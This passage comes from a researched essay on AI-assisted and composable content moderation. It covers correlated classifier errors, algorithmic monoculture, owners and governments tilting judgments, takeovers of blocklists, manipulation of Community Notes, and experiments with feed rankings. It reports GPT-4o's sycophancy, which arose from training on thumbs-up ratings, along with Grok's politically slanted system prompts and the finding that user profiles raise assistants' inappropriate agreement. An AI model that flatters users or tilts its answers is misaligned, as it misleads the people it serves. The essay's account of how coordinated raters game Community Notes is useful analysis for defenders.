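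The highest overall score came from a set-up that missed nearly three-quarters of the violations. Even with the full context, GPT-5.2 scored only 57.7%. On a separate set of Bluesky posts, Jev chose correctly between "safe" and "unsafe" 87% of the time, compared with the 70% it would have scored by calling every post safe. Naming the exact rule is a stricter test than choosing between two labels, so comparing these scores exaggerates how much worse models are at applying local norms.

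Past decisions helped Jev in most of these tests. In the six Reddit forums with the most data, adding past decisions to the written rules raised its score from 52.7% to 65.1%. On Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, past decisions raised the score from 29.4% to 51.6%. A central team and a community can both benefit from keeping a good record of past decisions, but a new or small community will have fewer of them.

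A service could let a model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. On the Bluesky posts, Jev was highly confident in 72% of its decisions, and 94% of those were right. With Reddit's rules and past decisions, it was highly confident in 41%, and only 68% of those were right, so a forum that relied on the model's confidence would still make many mistakes.

### Stacking filters and taking votes

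When a user subscribes to several labelers, the labelers' mistakes also accumulate. Suppose someone adds ten filters, each of which wrongly hides 5% of harmless posts, and the filters make their mistakes independently. A harmless post has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting past all ten, so together the filters hide about 40% of harmless posts. To keep the total at 5%, each filter could wrongly hide only about 0.5%.

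An app could instead hide a post only when most of the user's classifiers object. If five classifiers each err on 10% of posts, again independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three err together. The probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. The vote is more than ten times as reliable as any one of the classifiers.

Voting corrects mistakes because the classifiers are all built to give the same answer and err on different posts, but it doesn't settle disagreements of value. Suppose five communities each train a classifier that follows their own standard perfectly, and three of the classifiers would hide the joke about religious dress. The vote hides it, even though the other two classifiers made no mistake. The result depends on which communities are included, so adding two more could reverse it without anyone learning anything new about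 the joke.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The benefit of voting also depends on the classifiers making independent errors. Suppose a shared blind spot makes all five classifiers wrong on the same 5% of posts, and independent mistakes bring each one's total error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, six times as often as if all the errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

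*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. If *φ* is 0, nine models are worth nine votes, and if it is 1, they are worth one. The measured value was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the panel scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss in a different set of ten models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

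People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. This makes the result a weaker measure of mistakes but more relevant to contested judgments. Nine models can agree on a reading that most people reject, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a community wants.

Choosing a model from a different supplier only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. If every community picks the best model available, their classifiers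 will become more accurate but less independent.

This changes who the mistakes affect. If ten independent filters each wrongly hide 5% of harmless posts, 40% of those posts disappear from at least one filter, but almost none disappear from all ten. If the filters make identical mistakes, all ten hide the same 5%. Readers who stack filters lose far fewer harmless posts in the second case, but Sana, the comedian, is much worse off if her jokes are among that 5%.

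### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They show that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. This harm can occur without any unexpected shock. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that such a shock could hit everyone at once.

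In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

If both firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, and an error in the ranking can affect both hires. A separate evaluator would give the second firm an independent ranking. This helps because, under the model's assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. A less accurate rival also tends to leave better candidates for the other firm.

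Under these conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though their two hires would be better on average if neither firm did. The algorithm can be only moderately better than the humans, because a nearly perfect one would usually pick the two best candidates, and sharing it would do no harm.

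The theorem doesn't carry over directly to moderation, because a candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the other, while several labelers can approve the same post. The concern about people whom every system rejects carries over more easily. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this outcome by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. If three labelers each wrongly hide 10% of accounts and their errors are independent, all three should wrongly hide the same 0.1% of accounts. If all three actually hide the same 2%, the ratio is 20.

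Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components raises this ratio. Using credit and census data, they trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although their error rates were nearly identical to those of the other models. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing only group averages could miss it too.

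The results for shared base models were mixed. In a test on photographs, models built on a shared base were less likely to fail the same people than models that the researchers trained from scratch on one small dataset. But leaving the base model unchanged and adding a simple classifier on top made failures more alike than retraining the whole model did. Communities that only write different instructions for an unchanged model may therefore get less independence than those that retrain it on their own decisions, though the researchers didn't test written instructions.

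Some recent work finds less reason to worry about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of being shut out of every opportunity, and they conclude that the other objections are not decisive against monoculture in general. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much welfare is lost in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there.

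Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation helps explain the disagreement. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. But when each firm could hire only one person, using the same model gave successful applicants a better choice of jobs, because the favourites had several offers and could accept only one.

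Feeds lack that safeguard because one post can take the top place in all of them, whereas an applicant whom every firm wants can fill only one job and leaves the others open. The reassuring results about hiring are therefore weaker evidence that shared ranking models are harmless in feeds.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It might have encouraged someone furious with a colleague to send an email they would regret. How warm an assistant should be is a contested judgment, but OpenAI had not intended this behaviour and said it could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

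The problem came from training, in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. OpenAI had combined several changes that weakened its main score. One was a new score based on users' feedback, which probably made the flattery worse, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's forum. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. People may well like an answer that agrees with them even if it serves them badly later.

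The update did well in OpenAI's evaluations before release and in a limited trial that compared versions among real users. The trial was probably a poor check on this particular fault, because users who enjoyed being flattered could make the update look like a success. Expert testers provided a more independent check, and some thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI did not give their doubts enough weight and released the update anyway.

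OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, so the episode lasted about four days. The company could act quickly because it controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT. Its large audience probably helped too, since a fault that many people encounter soon draws public complaints.

The error was also serious because ChatGPT had so many users. It had 500 million a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used it during those four days. OpenAI also conceded there that "a single default can't capture every preference". Users could have asked the model to be blunt, but they would have had to notice the problem first, and those who most wanted reassurance were perhaps the least likely to notice it.

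OpenAI has since added an "alpha" testing phase and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. Such checks matter because central models change often. By early May 2025, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates (Willison, 2025).

### When nobody maintains a labeler

A labeler's mistakes reach only its subscribers, but they can last much longer than a central model's. Suppose the volunteers who run the interfaith group's labeler lose interest. If they shut it down, new posts will arrive without its labels, and subscribers may assume that nothing needed one. If they leave its software running, it will keep making the same mistakes and gradually miss more new slang. Each subscriber will then have to notice the problem and leave.

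Suppose the labeler has 50,000 subscribers, and that 100 million people a day used the flattering version of GPT-4o for four days. The labeler would have to stay faulty for about 22 years to cause as many person-days of exposure. This count ignores how serious each error is, and hiding a joke usually matters less than encouraging someone to do something reckless. Still, a small audience greatly limits the damage from neglect.

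That protection disappears if thousands of labelers run copies of the same flawed model. The error could then spread almost as widely as one in a central model and take far longer to fix. The flawed model's developer might publish a corrected version within days, but every operator would have to install it, and nobody would do so for an abandoned labeler.

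## Who can tilt the judgments

OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter people, but someone could also change a model's judgments on purpose. Suppose the mayor who wants to ban cars from the city centre also wants fewer people to see criticism of the plan. A friend who owns a platform could rank the critics' posts lower, or the national government could order the platform to hide them. The mayor's supporters could vote down notes that correct the mayor's claims. An ally could take over a popular blocklist and add the critics to it.

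| Who | What they must control | Whom they reach | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One model's instructions, training or ranking | Everyone who uses it | Staff, and users if the change is crude |
| Government | A company that fears fines, arrests or a ban | Everyone in the country who uses that company's app | The authors, if the company tells them |
| Organised raters | Enough of the ratings on the notes they target | Everyone who would have seen those notes | Researchers, if the ratings are public |
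| Curator | One list, labeler or feed | Its subscribers | The people it hides, but rarely its subscribers |

### What one default ranking is worth

An owner's strongest tool is probably the default feed, because most people never change it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a feed can change people's opinions. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and the default, which its algorithm ranked. Of the participants, 76% were using the default when they joined the study. Without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

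Switching the algorithm on made a difference. The table shows the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed before the study.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on the chronological feed | Assigned to the algorithmic feed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 |
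| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 |

These estimates are imprecise. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be from 0.8 to 10.2 points. If 5.5 points is right, putting a million similar people on the algorithmic feed would change about 55,000 minds on that question. The shifts seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

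The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest these attitudes are too rigid to move in a few weeks. An owner might therefore influence what people think about a war or a prosecution without making anyone change party.

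Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one held much the same opinions afterward as those who stayed. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people kept following them. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, using the algorithmic one for a while left their chronological feeds with 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed reacted differently because they were unlike everyone else, for instance in how much they wanted control.

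On Bluesky, a composable service, users who abandon a slanted feed still follow the accounts they found through it, so leaving may stop the curator's future influence without undoing its past effects.

The study does not show that Elon Musk, who owns X, or anyone else slanted the feed on purpose. The algorithm favoured engaging posts, and the posts it showed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. An earlier study found that the ranking algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, years before Musk bought the company, favoured right-wing content. Conservative posts were modestly more common in the algorithmic feed, at 17.1% compared with 14.6% in the chronological one, a difference few users would notice. The share of posts from news organisations differed much more, at 11.3% in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one.

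### Grok's changing instructions

An assistant's owner can change its answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Musk's company xAI had several public failures in 2025 after changing Grok's system prompt.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI let users read its prompts. According to Fortune (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it after people complained.

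On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised further checks. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company then posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for computer code.

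In July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and some users complained that it tilted to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). That same week, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that accidentally restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

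Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An owner who wants a slight tilt may therefore get a much cruder one that is easier to notice.

Outsiders can't easily check xAI's explanations, but even if they are all true, a single employee was able to change Grok's political answers for all its users on X at least twice. People noticed quickly because the changes were blatant or the prompt was public. An instruction to treat critics of one policy as slightly less credible might have lasted much longer, especially in a private prompt.

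Reading the prompt may not be enough either. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the researcher Simon Willison found Grok looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. A model can do this without an explicit instruction, so outsiders also have to test its behavior.

Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran such a test in October 2026, before the US midterm elections. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times per race, and insisted on a single name. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models named a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (92%) and GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Out of 1,437 requests to each model, Grok refused 375 and GPT refused 313.

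Convovo tested these models through the interface other companies use to build products on them. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test therefore did not reflect what ChatGPT's users experience. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get the apps to make largely similar recommendations, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*.

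The cause of the tilt is unclear. Both models could search the web in the main test. Without search, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its recommendations depended heavily on the sources it found. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed extra instructions in some of Grok's queries that users could not see. Neither finding shows that anyone at either company wanted these answers. The comparison was informative because the two models come from rival companies and lean in opposite directions. If every product used the same model, its leaning would be harder to recognise as a bias.

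### No single referee to pressure

Even a company that resists its owner's politics may give in to pressure from a government. Hingle (2025), in *'Composable Moderation' May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure*, describes the dilemma Bluesky faced after the Trump administration opened accounts there. Bluesky risked retaliation if it enforced its rules against those accounts, but if it didn't, it could lose the trust of communities that had joined the network to escape abuse.

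Hingle argues that composable moderation eases this problem because it leaves "no central referee to target". Bluesky has committed to marking a suspended account with a label that other apps can ignore, so a politician who wants a critic hidden everywhere would have to persuade every app.

Splitting the decision among independent labelers makes it very unlikely that a post is hidden from everyone, but it doesn't reduce the average share of users who lose it. Suppose a government wants a post hidden, and any operator it threatens has a 30% chance of giving in. If one company decides for everyone, there is a 30% chance that all users lose the post. If ten independent labelers each serve a tenth of users, an average of 30% of users still lose it, but the chance that all of them do is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

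The average share of users who lose the post could even rise, because a large company has lawyers and may contest a dubious order, whereas a volunteer may give in to the first threatening letter. If each labeler had a 60% chance of giving in, 60% of users would lose the post on average, twice as many as with the single company. But a government has to find and threaten ten operators, some of them abroad or anonymous, and may not think one post is worth the trouble.

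The calculation also assumes that users are spread evenly over the ten labelers. Hingle concedes that Bluesky still carries full responsibility for moderation across the network, and most users keep its defaults. If 90% of people rely on the company's judgments, a government that pressures the company reaches all of them, however many alternatives the other 10% use. Turkey was able to get accounts hidden in Bluesky's official app this way, even though other apps still showed them.

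App stores are another weak point. An open protocol makes it harder for a government to erase a post, but does much less to prevent the government from hiding it from most users. Most people install apps through Apple or Google, so a government that can't reach every labeler could ask those two companies to remove any app that shows the post. The threat alone might persuade a developer to make the government's preferred labeler compulsory. Users could still read the network in a web browser, but many would not bother.

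### Taking over a list

A curated list is much easier to take over than a platform. One person often controls a popular blocklist, and an outsider could buy it, steal the account, threaten its owner or offer to help a tired volunteer run it. Subscribers chose the list because they trusted the original owner, but the app applies the new owner's additions without asking subscribers to review them.

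Suppose the mayor's ally takes over a blocklist of 5,000 spam accounts and adds 20 critics of the car ban. The list grows by only 0.4% and still blocks spam as well as before. Subscribers stop seeing the critics but would have little reason to suspect anything. If they thought to check, the critics could find their names on the list, and a researcher who had saved an earlier copy could identify all 20 additions.

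Labelers carry a similar risk, although a label that produces a warning is easier to notice than one that hides a post. In a local news feed, a sudden run of posts praising the mayor would look odd, but readers might never notice if the feed's new owner only moved the mayor's critics down a few places. Bluesky's public records don't show how a feed ranked its posts for each person.

The damage from any one takeover is limited. Only about 1% of Bluesky accounts subscribe to its largest blocklist, while X's owner can change the default feed for the whole platform. But a takeover can still seriously harm one person. If most of the city's politically active users subscribe to the same list, a critic of the car ban could lose much of her relevant audience while remaining visible to millions of people elsewhere who don't care about the ban.

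Apps could make takeovers easier to spot by telling subscribers when a list changes hands, showing them recent additions, or delaying unusually large changes for a day. They could also let people subscribe to a fixed version of a list and approve updates themselves. But delays would give real spammers more time, and people who rarely open their settings probably wouldn't review updates. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each addition might protect more people, because it doesn't depend on subscribers paying attention.

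### Organised rating in Community Notes

Community Notes on X requires support from people who usually disagree. This should make it hard for one side to control, but organised groups have tried.

During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to remove corrective notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates, according to the news site Indicator. They voted against 97% of the notes on 84 posts, and an unusually high proportion of those notes lost their helpful rating. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. It also found that the group's arguments were sometimes right and that some of its attempts to remove notes failed. Columbia Journalism Review describes similar efforts by users on Telegram, a messaging app, to remove notes that X was already displaying.

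It is hard to tell how often this happens, because sincere disagreement can look the same. Nearly a third of displayed notes later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* links many of these disappearances to a wave of negative ratings after the note is displayed. These ratings come from people whose views differ from those of the note's author. Some of them may be acting together, but others may have just seen the note for the first time and disliked it.

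Simulations can separate the two, because researchers decide which raters are honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 invented notes. They made some raters vote against every helpful note that favoured one side. When about 20% of raters did this, the algorithm published none of that side's helpful notes, while the other side's were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, as few as 5% of raters voting this way could suppress nearly all of the targeted side's helpful notes.

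Five percent of X's raters would be tens of thousands of people, far more than the five accounts in the UK. But those accounts were trying to influence notes on only 84 posts, and a small group can supply a large share of the ratings on a few notes.

Truong and colleagues point out that such an attack leaves a trace. In their simulation, the share of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. X could watch for such a drop, but it would need a reliable way to tell which side each note favours, and the algorithm's own estimates of this become less accurate during an attack.

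A few very active raters also have a lot of influence, without necessarily doing anything wrong. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of all ratings. When they re-ran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 visible notes (3%) disappeared. The most active raters were also more partisan, judging by whose posts they defended. Anyone who could recruit or imitate ten such raters would gain far more influence than ten ordinary raters have.

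Organised raters can also try to get a bad note published. Researchers at Stanford and members of X's own Community Notes team studied this threat using real ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold for display. That figure applies to the core formula alone, and X has several further defences:

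- It looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously alike, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and waits for more ratings if a note then scores too low.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the main political divide.
- It now also calculates a score using only ratings that it asked contributors for, and keeps a note hidden if this differs too much from the overall score.

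The newest check works because a group that targets a note can't choose whom X asks to rate it. So the 10.7% figure probably overstates what a group could achieve on X today, though it is unclear by how much.

Most of these defences keep doubtful notes from appearing, but the documented campaigns tried to suppress notes. Discarding suspicious ratings can help with both problems. Requiring more support before X shows a note doesn't stop a group from voting it down, and may make that easier. Stricter checks can also delay notes, which already tend to arrive after most people have seen the post.

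Selvam and colleagues could find the weakness because X publishes its code and ratings. Attackers can study the same material, but outsiders could not have measured any of these problems without it. Users of an ordinary central classifier have no comparable way to find out whether organised complaints have influenced its training data.

### Which threats shrink and which ones move

A central model gives organised groups and opportunists fewer places to attack. Its owner can pay people to look for coordinated accounts, and nobody can take over the service by befriending a volunteer. The main threats become the owner and any government that can intimidate it. Published instructions and outside tests make it riskier for the owner to change the model secretly, but they don't stop an owner who is willing to change it openly.

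Composable models limit how much any one owner or curator can do, but they also give a determined group many small targets with little security and few people watching. Someone who wants to influence a whole country will still aim for the default, but targeting the list a critic's community uses may be a better way to silence her.

Bridging lets raters make individual decisions instead of the owner, so influence depends on who rates. X still sets the formula and could change it for everyone. A community that runs its own copy of a steerable model is safer from sudden changes, because the developer can't edit that copy's instructions. But any bias the model acquired in training can still tilt the judgments, and so can whoever in the community writes the policy.

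How well composable models protect against owners and governments therefore depends on how many people have left the default. If 95% of users still rely on it, capturing the default is worth almost as much as capturing a unified model. If half of them have moved to independent services, it is worth about half as much, and a government that banned the main app would leave working alternatives that many people already know how to use.

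## Effects on public debate and on the person who chooses

People who leave the default escape its owner's influence, but they may pick a feed that confirms their prejudices or an assistant that always takes their side. If enough of them do, they may lose the common ground that public argument needs. Suppose the local press publishes 100 stories about the car ban and each resident reads 20. If one ranking shows everyone the same 20 first, any two residents will have read the same stories. If each resident's filter picks 20 independently, two residents will have only four in common on average.

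Supporters of user-built models can reply that central feeds don't offer this common ground either. Facebook and X each run their own ranking system, which gives every user a different feed. They also rank posts largely by predicted engagement, which tends to favor hostile and sensational ones. A fair test therefore compares chosen filters with the feeds people have now.

### Three experiments with other rankings

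Hostile political posts seem to make people colder towards the other side. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that re-ordered their feeds for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as contempt for the other party or support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, about 11 a day on average.

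Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise (the first is plausibly between 0.2 and 4.1), but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the change. People who saw fewer of these posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though surveys after the experiment showed no clear difference in mood.

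The re-ordering had no measurable effect on how much people posted, liked or shared. Across all groups, 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience. This helps a platform that wants to make its feed calmer. It is a problem for supporters of choice, because if people can't notice the difference between two rankings, they have to choose by name or reputation.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 election. Some participants kept the feed rankings used by Facebook, Reddit and X. For the rest, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

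| Ranking | What it did | Fall in polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging up, toxic down | Also lowered insults, outrage and similar content | 0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which a side took an unexpected view | Not significant |
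| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | 0.044 |

Averaged over all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. That effect is small. A randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.8% of the time.

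The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change offset roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, so it isn't directly comparable with the two-degree change in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which measured only warmth towards the other party.

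Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed significantly. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed. The polarization result would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect.

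The other two outcomes that changed were time spent on the platforms and users' reported experience. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change measurably.

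The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the team had done little testing with users, and that seeing more news about the other side may simply be unpleasant. If so, some feeds that improve public debate are ones few people would choose. The ranking that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones looks more promising, because it reduced polarization without measurably worsening users' experience. Of the five rankings tested, it is also the closest to the one in MySky, which several team members later built.

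The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people scroll on their phones. They also expect that less polarized users would share less polarizing material with their friends, and that politicians and journalists would start writing for the new ranking. These last two effects depend on many people having the ranking. If only 1% of a network's users had a custom feed, politicians would have almost no reason to write differently.

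Neither experiment built an engagement-ranked feed to compare with the alternatives. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (William Brady and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports one that did. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third favoured constructive posts and penalised both toxic posts and accounts that posted more than five times in a day.

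According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. People on the third, diversified feed saw less toxic content than those on the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

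This supports the reply that engagement ranking already distorts public debate, at least on a network whose users lean left. The evidence that engagement ranking makes people dislike each other is weaker. Stray and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that brought back chronological feeds, limited reshares or showed fewer like-minded sources. None of these changes reduced polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect on X either. The content ranked near the top may matter more than whether an algorithm does the ranking.

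### Assigned feeds and chosen feeds

In all three experiments, researchers assigned each participant a ranking. Brady's participants had to keep the assigned feed as their default for eight weeks, log in twice a day, and interact with something at least three times a week. These studies show that other rankings can help a little and that outsiders can build them, but they don't show that people would choose them.

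Brady's team promised participants that they could keep their feed afterwards. The share who kept it for several months would be better evidence of demand than any enjoyment rating.

People with the most toxic feeds may be the quickest to leave a calmer one. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that delivered posts to users at random. Those who had previously seen more toxic content were more likely to disengage from the platform. On a composable service, they could switch back to a feed like their old one without leaving.

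In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set the values that ranked their own feeds. The resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feed. This shows that a feed built on chosen values can look very different, but not that users will still prefer it after a month. The paper takes the result as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect what users want, which goes a little too far. Sorting posts by length might also produce an uncorrelated order, but that wouldn't show that people want longer posts.

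Choosing can also change how people see the same posts. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed participants identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic politics. People offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were never offered it. In a follow-up, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mixture. The researchers suggest that choice raises expectations, or that some people rate harshly to "train" the algorithm.

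People's choices may partly reflect the decisions of whoever designed the menu. *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) describes trials by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which adults using a mock-up of a social platform chose either "All content types" or "Reduced sensitive content". *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* reports on an experiment with the same kind of control, in which a default influenced what people chose. After browsing, people whom the default had steered away from "Reduced sensitive content" switched no more often than people who had chosen without a default.

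### Assistants that learn to agree

People may end up with a flattering assistant without choosing one. Many assistants remember earlier conversations or keep a short profile of the user, and either can make the assistant more agreeable. A good assistant should agree when the user is right, but researchers call it sycophancy when the assistant agrees even though the user needs correcting.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to get the model to agree when it shouldn't. They repeated the test with a one-paragraph profile of the person before each message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

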